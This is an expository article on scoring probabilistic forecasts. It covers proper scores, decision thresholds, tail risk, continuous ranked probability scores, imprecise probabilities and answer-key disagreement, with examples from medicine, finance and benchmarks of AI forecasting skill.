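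Log loss can also give too much weight to differences between very small probabilities. Levinstein considers the chance that a house will burn down within a year. An owner who puts it at 1% will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, so that difference matters. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would hardly affect the owner's decisions, and log loss still penalizes those two estimates by substantially different amounts if the house burns down.

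Accuracy puts all the weight on the threshold c = 1/2. Every error there carries a loss of one half, so accuracy equals 1 minus twice the average loss. This threshold applies when the forecaster must choose between "yes" and "no"; when the choice is between answering and abstaining, plain accuracy implies a threshold of zero. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes the corresponding error score as proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who is 90% confident gets the best expected score by reporting 90%, but would do equally well by reporting 55% or 100%.

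Outside quizzes, the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad. Flores and colleagues give the example of screening for prostate cancer, where a miss can lead to death and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Treatment has that side effect whether or not the patient needed it, so a threshold of one half implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death. Few patients would agree, and the rest would differ in how they compared the two.

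### Estimating the score from one question per event

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) shows how a tester can estimate a model's Brier score when the provider hides its probabilities. For each event, the tester picks a threshold T at random between 0 and 1 and finds out only whether the model's probability is at least T. The tester then calculates the loss from the resulting decision and doubles it to estimate the Brier score.

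Suppose the hidden forecast is 90% and the event happens. Nine times in ten, T falls below 0.9, the answer is "yes" and the penalty is zero. One time in ten, T falls above 0.9, the answer is "no" and the doubled penalty, 2(1 − T), averages 0.1. The average penalty over many tries is therefore 0.01, which equals the Brier score of a 90% forecast for an event that happens.

Asking only one question per event makes the estimate noisier. Plaud and colleagues prove that the random thresholds add a variance of at most 1/3 per event. Over 1,000 events, that amounts to a standard error of at most about 0.018, small enough to distinguish the two forecasters at the start of this section, whose scores differ by 0.12. Two good models might differ by only 0.005, which would take many times more events to detect. For log loss, the added noise has no such limit when a model makes very confident mistakes,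 so Plaud and colleagues recommend picking more of the thresholds near 0 and 1.

The method works on some commercial language models because their interfaces let a user raise or lower the chance that the model produces a particular word. If the model must reply "A" or "B", the right adjustment makes it reply "A" only when its original probability for "A" is at least a chosen threshold, T. Plaud and colleagues tried this on four small models with published weights, so they could check the estimates against the real probabilities. They also used the yes-or-no replies to correct the models' overconfidence or underconfidence, and on average achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities. The method measures the probabilities with which a model picks its words, which may differ from the confidence it states when asked.

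### The metrics that researchers use

Proper scores are uncommon in published work on classifiers, the programs that sort cases into classes. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to analyze 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning in general), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). The percentages below refer to papers with binary, or two-class, classifiers.

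| Conference | Papers reporting accuracy | Papers reporting AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| ICML | 55.8% | Second most common metric |
| FAccT | 61.3% | Second most common metric |
| CHIL | 33.6% | 78.8% |

Fewer than 15% of the papers reported a proper score such as the Brier score or log loss. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, confirmed the general pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers, so the exact percentages may be off by a few points. The gap between the share of papers reporting accuracy and the share reporting proper scores would close only if a great many papers had been misread.

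AUC-ROC, the usual choice in health research, is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than one without it. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every forecast would leave it unchanged. It therefore suits a hospital choosing the ten patients most at risk for its ten intensive care beds, but not a doctor deciding whether one patient's risk justifies a drug. The statistician David Hand showed that for a well-calibrated model, AUC-ROC is also an average of the harm from errors across thresholds, but with weights that depend on the model's own scores. A missed cancer can therefore count more against one model than another tested on the same patients, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) calls undesirable.

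Flores and colleagues conclude that most researchers use metrics that do not match the decisions their models will inform. They have weaker evidence for this than for which metrics appear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that the decisions were overwhelmingly independent of one another, unlike decisions about allocating hospital beds, but they left this judgment out of their review summary because it required more complex reasoning.

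### The objection from medicine

Proper scores also have critics. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017) imagine surgeons who need to know whether a cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, while leaving diseased ones behind lets the cancer return. The cancer has spread in 20% of patients. A specific test correctly clears 95% of the patients whose cancer has not spread but finds only half of those whose cancer has. A sensitive test finds 95% of the patients whose cancer has spread but clears only half of the others.

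| Result per 100 patients | Specific test | Sensitive test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found | 10 | 19 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 1 |
| Needless operations | 4 | 40 |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Total harm, counting a miss as 19 needless operations | 194 | 59 |

The last row applies to a surgeon who would operate at a 5% risk. The sensitive test is far better for that surgeon, even though the specific test has a much better Brier score.

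Part of the gap arises because these Brier scores treat a positive result as a forecast of 100% and a negative result as 0%. If the forecast is instead the actual share of patients with that result who have the disease, the scores are 0.117 for the specific test and 0.139 for the sensitive one. The scores still rank the tests in the wrong order for this surgeon. After a negative result on the specific test, 10 of 86 patients still have the disease, a risk of about 12%. A surgeon who operates whenever the risk is at least 5% would operate on all 86 anyway, so the test would not change any decisions.

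Assel and colleagues trace the problem to the Brier score's dependence on how common a disease is, while Flores and colleagues trace it to the averaging over thresholds. If surgeons follow the test results, the sensitive test is more useful at thresholds below 20% and the specific test is more useful at thresholds above it. The Brier score gives all thresholds equal weight, so four fifths of the weight goes to those above 20%, although no surgeon in this example would use them.

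Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead, which is the share of patients whom doctors correctly treat minus c/(1 − c) times the share they treat needlessly. At a threshold of 5% it is 0.169 for the sensitive test and 0.098 for the specific one. Doctors who are unsure of the threshold can plot net benefit across a range of them, a method called decision curve analysis. Zhu and colleagues show that at any single threshold, net benefit ranks models in the same order as weighting needless treatments by c and missed cases by 1 − c. The objection from Assel and colleagues is therefore to the choice of thresholds, and they say they have used Brier scores themselves in the early stages of building a model. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, found a similar fault in the F score, another popular measure, which combines the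 share of positive results that are correct with the share of cases found.

### Restricting the range of thresholds

Flores and colleagues keep the averaging but limit it to thresholds that someone might really use. For a range from a to b, they replace any forecast below a with a and any forecast above b with b. Such a change cannot affect a decision at any threshold inside the range. If s′ is the adjusted forecast, y the outcome and y′ the outcome adjusted in the same way, the average cost for one event is:

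[(y − s′)² − (y − y′)²] / (2(b − a))

This formula again includes the factor of 2 that their published version omits. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, it gives half the Brier score. For thresholds from 5% to 20%, the average loss is about 0.059 for the sensitive lymph node test and 0.093 for the specific one, so the sensitive test now ranks first, as a surgeon would want.

Restricting the range of thresholds also changed a ranking on real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer exceeds some threshold, which guidelines have set at 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. The tuned model had the worst Brier score over all thresholds, 0.0415 compared with 0.0263 for each of the others. But it had the best score when only thresholds between 1.66% and 3% were counted,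 about 18% lower than the others.

The restricted score is proper but not strictly proper, so a model could output a 0.1% risk for a woman whose risk is really 1% without scoring any worse. This does no harm as long as every doctor's threshold stays within the range. If a new guideline moved the threshold outside that range, the score would not show that the model was unreliable there.

Zhu and colleagues prefer weights that peak at the most likely threshold and tail off on either side. One of their examples peaks at 12.5%, where a miss is seven times as bad as a false alarm. They point out that a young cancer patient might accept surgery at a 10% risk and an older one only at 20%, so a 15% risk would lead to different decisions. Flores and colleagues reply that doctors can name the lowest and highest sensible thresholds more easily than they can describe the shape of a curve. That seems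 right, though a range that starts at 5% gives no weight to a threshold of 4.9% and full weight to one of 5.1%. A designer can check whether this matters by moving the limits a little and seeing whether the ranking changes.

### Choosing a metric

The choice depends mainly on what the designer knows about the people who will act on the forecasts.

| What the designer knows about the threshold | Suitable metric |
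|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same known threshold | Average cost or net benefit at that threshold; accuracy only if it is 50% |
| It lies within a plausible range | Brier score or log loss restricted to that range, or weighted towards the likeliest thresholds |
| Almost nothing, or users differ widely | Brier score; log loss if many users act on very small or very large probabilities |

These metrics suit decisions that people can make one at a time. When places are limited, as with intensive care beds, the designer can count how many of the chosen patients needed a bed, or use AUC-ROC if the number of places is not yet known. All of these metrics also treat every miss at a given threshold as equally serious, so they are poorly suited to outcomes that vary in severity, such as falls.

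A designer who is unsure which row applies should record the probabilities themselves, because anyone can later turn them into decisions at any threshold or into a Brier score.

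## What does the probability of a yes-or-no event leave out?

Suppose a town's engineers put the chance of a flood next year at 10%, and nobody could make a better estimate. The figure still leaves out how deep the water would be, which the council needs to know before choosing between sandbags and a wall. It also leaves out how strong the evidence is, whether it is a century of river records or one engineer's guess.

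### The size of the outcome

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) distinguished bets that pay a fixed amount if an event happens from exposures whose gain or loss varies with the event's size. They argued that most real exposures are of the second kind and that yes-or-no forecasts capture them poorly. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for running forecasting tournaments, have since disagreed in print about what such tournaments are worth.

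*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020) describes a trader whose manager asks whether the market will go up or down. The trader says up. The manager gets angry after discovering that the trader's positions will make money if the market goes down.

The trader can consistently forecast a rise and bet on a fall. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. The expected change is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10, or −2.3%. The best yes-or-no forecast is "up", but the better bet is on a fall. Over a long period, such forecasts would be right 70% of the time, but anyone who bought shares because of them would lose money.

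People can also lose money when they correctly predict an event but misjudge its size. According to Taleb, the bank Morgan Stanley tried to protect itself against a collapse in property prices in 2007. Its positions would make money if prices fell a little but lose money if they fell a lot. Prices did collapse, as the bank had predicted, and it lost $10 billion on those positions.

Taleb accepts that some outcomes are binary, such as who wins a presidential election or whether one patient survives for a given period. For casualties in a war, damage from an earthquake or sales of a new product, he thinks a yes-or-no outcome is the wrong thing to forecast.

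### How much the largest losses add

One could try to put size back by multiplying the probability of a disaster by a typical loss. Taleb's main theorem shows when this works. Let X be the loss, K some high level of loss, and P(K) the probability that X exceeds K. The theorem compares two quantities:

- the expected loss from outcomes above K, which is the average of X when every outcome at or below K counts as zero
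- K × P(K), the figure that results from treating every outcome above K as a loss of exactly K.

As K grows, the ratio of the first quantity to the second tends to 1 if X has thin tails, as in the bell-shaped normal distribution. A loss that exceeds a very high level then usually exceeds it by only a little. If X follows a power law, meaning that P(K) is proportional to K^(−α) for large K, where α is called the tail index, the ratio tends to α/(α − 1). Doubling K then divides the probability by 2^α, however large K is. A smaller α makes enormous losses more likely.

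The power-law result follows from a formula that Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) give in *The Probability Conflation*. The expected loss from outcomes above K is:

K × P(K) + ∫ₖ^∞ P(x) dx

The integral adds up the chances of passing every level beyond K.

1. For a power law, P(x) = Cx^(−α), where C is a constant.
2. If α is greater than 1, the integral is CK^(1−α)/(α − 1), which equals K × P(K)/(α − 1).
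3. Adding K × P(K) gives K × P(K) × α/(α − 1).

With α = 1.15, the ratio is 1.15/0.15, or about 7.7. If α is 1 or less, the integral has no finite value. The table gives the ratio at several levels of K for a normal distribution centred on zero and for two power laws.

| Chance of a loss above K | Normal distribution | Power law, α = 3 | Power law, α = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.37 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
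| 1 in 100 | 1.15 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.09 | 1.5 | 7.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.06 | 1.5 | 7.7 |

A forecaster can be exactly right that a loss has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exceeding K and still underestimate the expected loss from such events. Multiplying K by that probability gives a figure that is about 8% too low for the normal distribution and 87% too low for the power law with α = 1.15.

A probability and an expected gain can move in opposite directions. Taleb takes a quantity with a fixed average and a long upper tail, such as the value of a risky start-up, and increases its spread. In his formula, raising the spread from 0.5 to 2 lowers the chance of an above-average result from 40% to 16%. But the share of the average that comes from above-average results rises from 60% to 84%, because the rarer successes are much larger. An investor who picked start-ups by their chance of beating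 the average would avoid the ones with the largest possible successes.

Taleb also uses the theorem to question the psychological finding that people overestimate the chance of rare dangers such as floods, tornadoes and botulism. He suggests that people asked about floods consider how bad a flood could be, so an answer that is too high as a probability may be sensible as an estimate of harm. He accepts that people overestimate small probabilities in experiments that state the odds and offer one fixed prize. His explanation of the flood answers is plausible, but he reports no experiment that would distinguish it from the usual one.

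### Tetlock's defence of yes-or-no tournaments

An American intelligence agency sponsored Tetlock's tournaments, in which volunteers estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. Those with exceptional records became known as superforecasters. In 2022, Taleb and two co-authors called this research a "masquerade", arguing that such contests cannot measure the risk of extreme events.

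Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments never had that aim. The sponsor wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the organisers chose events that experts judged between 10% and 90% likely. On more than 400 such questions over four years, the superforecasting teams had Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

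Their second argument is that focusing on disasters doesn't remove the need to judge probabilities. Campaigners have described catastrophes that might follow from genetically modified crops or from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. A government that took precautions against every such possible catastrophe would have to ban almost everything. If it takes precautions against only some of them, it must judge the others too improbable to matter, which is a probability judgment even without a number.

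Tetlock and colleagues use hypothetical figures, based on earlier tournaments, to show what better forecasts could contribute. To catch half of all real threats, a superforecaster would raise a false alarm in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster. If they had to catch 99% of threats, the rates would rise to 90% and 96%. The advantage is smaller for someone determined to miss almost nothing, so on these figures Taleb has less reason to value superforecasters than an agency with limited money for investigating threats does.

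Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their training and selection methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and acknowledge that nobody has tested how rare events must be before it disappears. For the risk of a war that kills millions, they recommend asking forecasters for a full probability distribution over outcomes and using a score, such as log loss, that heavily penalises those who gave a very low probability to what happened.

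The rejoinder by Taleb and colleagues also argues that a small error in a probability can correspond to an enormous error in the size of the event. The error in the probability is limited because a probability lies between 0 and 1, but the error in the size can be far larger. Under a power law with a tail index (α) of 0.5, for example, the loss that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded is four times the loss that has a 1% chance. They put the tail index for both pandemics and wars well below 1. They also ask whether raising the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would help anyone in practice. It would help only people whose threshold for acting lies between those two figures.

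They go too far, though, in saying that skill at predicting P(K) provides no information about the expected loss above K. In their own formula, that loss is calculated entirely from the probabilities of exceeding different levels. The probabilities at every level together determine the loss, though a single one does not.

### A ladder of yes-or-no questions

A test designer can therefore recover much of the missing information about size by asking the same question for a series of increasing thresholds. Here are some invented forecasts for the town's flood damage next year.

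| Level of damage | Chance of exceeding it | Chance of damage between this level and the next |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 10% | 5% |
| £10 million | 5% | 2% |
| £20 million | 3% | 1.5% |
| £50 million | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| £100 million | 1% | 1%, with no upper limit |

Subtracting each probability from the one above it gives the last column, a rough distribution of the damage. The method also exposes some inconsistent forecasts. Someone who gave a 3% chance of damage above £20 million and a 4% chance of damage above £50 million would have made a mistake, since every flood that causes more than £50 million of damage also causes more than £20 million.

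The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends this to every possible level. A forecaster supplies F(x), the probability that the outcome will be at most x, for every x. If the outcome turns out to be y, the score is:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was at most x and 0 if it was higher. At each level x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the yes-or-no question of whether the outcome is at most x, and the integral adds these scores over all levels. A lower total is better, and it has the same units as the outcome.

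Suppose the true answer is 30. A forecaster who is certain the answer is 20 gives F a value of 0 below 20 and 1 above it. This forecast is completely wrong at every level between 20 and 30, so the CRPS is 10, the same as the size of the error. A forecaster who thinks all values between 10 and 40 are equally likely scores about 3.3. If the answer had been 20, the first forecaster would have scored 0 and the second about 3.3 again. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a continuously updated test of forecasting models, uses the CRPS to compare models that give a single number with models that give a distribution.

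### Why the top of the ladder stays hard

No finite ladder can fully describe losses that have no upper limit. In the flood example, damage up to £100 million contributes between £0.75 million and £2.15 million to the expected annual loss, depending on where it falls between the levels. Adding levels would bring those two bounds closer together. The five probabilities in the table don't determine how much the 1% chance of damage above £100 million contributes. The contribution is about £1.1 million if such floods cause £110 million of damage on average. If damage above £100 million instead follows a power law with α = 1.15, the average is about £767 million and the contribution is about £7.7 million.

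A question about damage above £1 billion would help to distinguish them. Under the power law, the probability of such a flood in any given year is about 0.07%, so the town would see one about every 1,400 years. Records from many towns would shorten the wait, but floods in neighbouring towns tend to happen together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent floods. Taleb observes that matching an open-ended payoff exactly would take an infinite series of yes-or-no bets.

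The problem is smaller for a user whose losses are capped. An insurer that will pay at most £100 million for a flood needs to know the chance of reaching that sum, but not how far the damage exceeds it.

The CRPS can also make large improvements in the tail look trivial. *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models* (2026) compares two methods of forecasting electricity demand. One was 14% better than the other at predicting the level that demand has only a 1% chance of falling below, which matters to anyone planning for unusual days. Its CRPS was only 1.2% better, because the extremes contribute little to the total score.

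Many researchers approximate the CRPS from nine quantiles, the values that the outcome has a 10%, 20%, ..., 90% chance of falling below. *LiveHouse-TS* and *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) both use this method, and the latter acknowledges that it omits the outer tails. A model could therefore predict the worst tenth of outcomes very badly without getting a worse score.

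For losses with a tail index of 1 or less, even a perfect forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, so a few disasters will dominate any average score. Scoring the logarithm of the outcome avoids this and makes scores easier to compare, but the scores no longer measure the amount of harm. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 10 deaths when 100 people die is the same error as predicting 1 million when 10 million die.

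### What forecasting benchmarks ask of AI systems

ForecastBench, one of the best-known tests of AI forecasting, contained only yes-or-no questions when its organisers compared AI systems with superforecasters in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had probably matched the superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to adjust statistically for the difficulty of newer questions.

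Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* had objected earlier in the year that most of the company's clients need a distribution over several outcomes or a range of numbers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the institute evidently saw a gap too, since it planned to add questions about quantiles in the autumn of 2026.

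Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, already asks AI systems for full probability distributions in its FutureEval tournaments, on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Each system's score depends on the logarithm of the probability it gave to values near the true one. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. A negative score in the table means that the AI team did worse.

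| Type of question | Questions in spring 2026 | AI team's score, second quarter of 2025 | AI team's score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 63 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | 9 | −32.9 | −5.0 |
| Numeric | 21 | −23.2 | +3.5 |

In about a year, the AI team went from well behind the professionals on numeric questions to slightly ahead. Metaculus warns against relying on this breakdown by question type, since 21 questions are too few to establish who was better. Still, the results give no sign that distributions remain a particular weakness of the best systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led the following tournament by only 0.26 points per question across all types, a difference well within the range of chance.

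Individual models without the elaborate software of a tournament entry have been worse at judging their own uncertainty about numbers. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models 1,000 questions drawn from news articles. For each question, the models gave a 90% prediction interval, a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the answer. They could search a collection of older articles first. The best model's ranges (Gemini 3.1 Pro) contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst model's (DeepSeek v3.2) 61.5%. All 11 models were overconfident, although newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did better than their predecessors. The companies have released several newer models since the study.

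A model could capture every answer by giving very wide ranges, so the study also used a proper score that penalises width. For a 90% interval, this score is the width plus 20 times the answer's distance outside the interval, and lower is better. If the answer is 25, a range of 10 to 20 scores 110, while a range of 5 to 30 scores 25. Qin and Andriushchenko applied the score to logarithms so that questions about millions would not outweigh questions about percentages.

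The models' ranges missed the true answer most often when it was very large. When the true answer was between 1 and 10, most models' ranges contained it more than 80% of the time, but when it was above 100,000, the rate for most models was below 65%. Part of this decline could occur even with perfect forecasts, because grouping questions by their true answers puts surprisingly large outcomes in the top group, and a sensible range is most likely to miss those. This probably does not explain the whole decline, since the answers differ so much in size from group to group. Grouping the questions by what the models predicted would be safer.

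In some other areas where models forecast numbers, evaluations still rarely ask for a distribution. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) mainly scores single-number forecasts because most of the language-model methods it covers produce nothing else. To calculate a CRPS, the study sampled ten forecasts from every method. Three language models scored better than three models built specifically for time series. But ten samples contain little information about outcomes rarer than one in ten, so the comparison barely tests how well the models forecast the tails.

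### The evidence behind a probability

The probability of a yes-or-no event leaves out how easily new evidence would change it. If a coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is about 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the two candidates for mayor of a distant town might also give each a 50% chance of winning. A binary test and the Brier score would both treat these forecasts alike. But a single opinion poll could raise that person's forecast for one candidate to 80%, while ten more tosses should hardly change the forecast for the coin.

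The economist John Maynard Keynes called the missing quantity the weight of evidence in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Relevant new evidence always adds weight, whether it raises the probability, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Five heads in ten tosses and 500 heads in 1,000 support the same probability, but the 1,000 tosses provide much more weight. Keynes thought weight ought to matter in some decisions but admitted he found it hard to say how.

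In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which people seem to care whether the odds are known. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion. A person wins $100 for correctly naming the colour of a ball drawn at random. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the first urn.

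No single set of probabilities fits this preference. Someone who would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second must think red is less than 50% likely in the second, and the same reasoning applies to black. But the two probabilities must add up to 100%, since every ball in the second urn is red or black.

One response is to allow imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion as a range or set of probabilities, with a wider range when the person knows less. A person might give heads on the tested coin a probability of 50%, and a red ball from the unknown urn anywhere between 20% and 80%. If a ticket pays $1 when the ball is red, the person would buy it for less than 20 cents, would sell it for more than 80 cents, and might decline to trade at prices in between.

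The philosopher Adam Elga objected to imprecise probabilities in 2010. Suppose someone's probability for a claim ranges from 20% to 80%, and they are offered two bets. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Each bet alone has an expected value anywhere between −$5 and +$10, so a cautious person may refuse both. But anyone who accepts both is certain to gain $5. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can reply that someone who knows both bets are coming should consider them together and accept. That person then needs a rule for choosing across a series of decisions, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

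### Why ranges are hard to score

Ordinary scores do not show whether a forecaster has a range of probabilities in mind. Suppose her range is 20% to 80%, she has to announce one number, and she judges each option by its worst case. Announcing 50% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 whatever the true chance is. Announcing 20% gives a worse expected score, 0.52, if the true chance is 80%. She therefore announces 50%, as she would for the tested coin.

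If a forecaster announces a range of probabilities, a tester might score the upper end if the event happens and the lower end if it does not. A forecaster who always announced "0% to 100%" would then get a perfect score without knowing anything. The tester could penalize wide ranges, but a forecaster with little evidence might then score better by announcing a narrower range than her evidence supports.

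In 2012, the statisticians and philosophers Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that this difficulty is general. No score that is a single real number is strictly proper for imprecise forecasts, meaning that none makes the honest range the only best reply. They also found a strictly proper score with more than one part, for forecasters who follow certain decision rules, such as judging options by the worst case. It compares forecasts on the first part and uses the next only to break ties. Such a score would be awkward for a leaderboard, which needs one total for each model.

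### When one number is enough

Bayesians, who represent every uncertain opinion by exact probabilities, reply that one number is enough for any given decision about a yes-or-no event. Someone who knows the losses can set a threshold for acting and compare the probability with it. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents to someone who is 50% confident of heads, whether that confidence comes from 1,000 tosses or none. Even a forecaster who refuses to give a probability of rain still has to decide whether to take an umbrella.

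On this view, the strength of the evidence matters when the person can choose to find out more. Suppose a doctor puts an elderly patient's risk of dizziness from a drug at 15%, and would withhold the drug if the risk were above 20%. If the 15% comes from a large trial of very similar patients, the doctor prescribes the drug and has little reason to investigate. But suppose the 15% is an average of two risks that the doctor considers equally likely, 5% if the patient's kidneys work well and 25% if they do not. Without further information, the doctor should still prescribe.

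A blood test could change that decision. If the loss is 0.2 for withholding the drug needlessly and 0.8 for causing dizziness, prescribing at once has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.12. With the test, the doctor prescribes if the risk is 5%, with an expected loss of 0.04, and withholds the drug if the risk is 25%, with an expected loss of 0.15. The average is 0.095, so the test is worth ordering if it costs less than 0.025 on the same scale. The doctor could not have worked this out from the 15% probability alone.

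This reply assumes that the doctor can list the possibilities in advance. Leonard Savage, who gave the Bayesian theory of decisions its best-known foundation in 1954, called such a simplified list a small world. His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, the cook can write down all six possible results.

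Savage did not think people could plan their whole lives this way. He considered it ridiculous to try even for a picnic, and he could give no general rule for choosing a small world that leaves out nothing important. The cook's list, for example, does not include a guest who is allergic to eggs. A Bayesian can add a category for "something else" and give it a probability of 2%, but it is hard to attach a loss to possibilities that nobody has thought of. Forecasting questions largely avoid the problem by stating exactly what will count as a yes, but people who act on the forecasts still have to deal with whatever the question left out.

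### Testing how much a forecaster knows

A tester can learn how strong a forecaster's evidence is without scoring ranges, by asking more yes-or-no questions. For example, a second coin might have an unknown bias, with every value equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both this coin and the tested coin, but the chance of two heads in a row is about 25% for the tested coin and 33% for the second. If the next three tosses all come up heads, the chance of heads on the fourth is still about 50% for the tested coin but 80% for the second.

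All of these are ordinary probabilities, and a tester can score them with the Brier score. For an election, the tester could ask how likely a candidate is to win, and how likely the candidate would be to win if next week's poll showed a ten-point lead. The tester can score the second forecast only if the poll shows that lead, so a reliable result takes many more questions than usual.

*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to this. It asked language models for a probability distribution for each of 178 statistics that they were unlikely to have read anywhere, such as the average weight of American adults with a particular combination of illnesses. The models' distributions were about as good as estimates made from five random observations of the real data. The models tested are now old, and the best of them was OpenAI's o4-mini, so the study is a better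 guide to the method than to current systems.

A distribution that is not very accurate can still be useful when combined with data. Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's distributions with random samples and checked how often the result beat an estimate from the sample alone. For health statistics, it did so 70% of the time with five observations and 50% with thirty, by which point the model's distribution no longer helped. For company finances, the rate rose from 70% with five observations to 82% with thirty. The difference may arise because a few very large companies raise most of the money. A random sample of thirty companies can easily miss all of them, so its average can still be a poor estimate, while thirty people's cholesterol readings would already give a good one.

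## What should a test do when experts disagree about the right answer?

Every score described so far compares a reply with a correct answer. A forecast can eventually be checked against what happened. But for a question such as whether a new symptom makes a stroke more likely, the test designer usually has to ask experts, who may disagree.

Experts can disagree for several reasons, and a test designer needs to know which one applies because the remedies differ. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* describes an exam from which examiners had to drop a surprising number of seemingly good questions because a panel of experts gave conflicting answers. Some experts had marked the wrong reply by accident, and others were mistaken about the answer. Some questions had ambiguities that their writers and reviewers had missed. For the rest, the examiners could not tell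 whether the question was good or bad.

| Fault | What happens when the judges compare reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error in the key | They agree that the key is wrong | Correct the key |
| Ambiguous question | They find that they read it differently, and agree on each reading | Rewrite the question |
| Real disagreement | They read it the same way and still differ | Keep the range of answers, or drop the question |

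The dispute over the word "frontcourt" in a basketball report comes from ambiguity. When two surgeons have read the same scans and still disagree about whether to operate, the disagreement is real, and rewording the question would not settle it.

### How errors in the key limit a score

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and for several years it was the standard measure of what a language model knew. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked thousands of MMLU questions by hand. They estimated that about 6.5% contained an error, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. The faults included wrong answer keys, unclear wording, and questions with several right answers or none.

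Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of a test's questions. A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%. A model that scored 97% must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 2% of the questions, perhaps because it had seen the key during training, so a score above 95% is a bad sign.

These errors hardly matter for a model that scores 60%, since they account for at most 5 of the 40 marks it loses in every 100. For a model that scores 94%, they could account for 5 of the 6. Anyone studying that model's failures to find out what it didn't know would then mostly be studying mistakes in the test. An ambiguous question lowers the highest score a good model can expect by less than an error does, because the model will sometimes choose the reading used in the answer key, but it adds luck to the comparison between models.

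### Keeping the spread of judgements

When the disagreement is real, a designer can record how many judges gave each answer. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 judgements on each of 4,645 questions about what a sentence implies, such as whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The best models of the time were almost always right where people agreed and barely better than chance where people were divided, a difference that a single accuracy figure had hidden by averaging the two.

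A tester can compare the spread of human answers with the probabilities that a model gives to each answer. A simple measure of the distance between them is half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the share of the model's probability that would have to move to match the human answers. Suppose 60% of judges say the second sentence follows from the first, 10% say it contradicts the first, and 30% say neither. The three models below are invented.

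| Model | Follows | Neither | Contradicts | Marked against the majority | Distance from the judges | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1% | 1% | Right | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| B | 55% | 35% | 10% | Right | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| C | 45% | 50% | 5% | Wrong | 0.20 | 0.61 |

Model A beats model C under majority marking but loses to it on both other measures, because A gives a confident answer to a question that divides the judges. The last column scores each model against one randomly chosen judge by summing the squared differences over the three answers. If the judges' shares are p and the model's probabilities are q, the expected score is Σ(q − p)² + 1 − Σp². The first term is zero when the model's probabilities match the judges' shares, and no model can reduce the rest, which is 0.54 here. A tester can therefore use this score with only a few judges per question, provided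 there are many questions.

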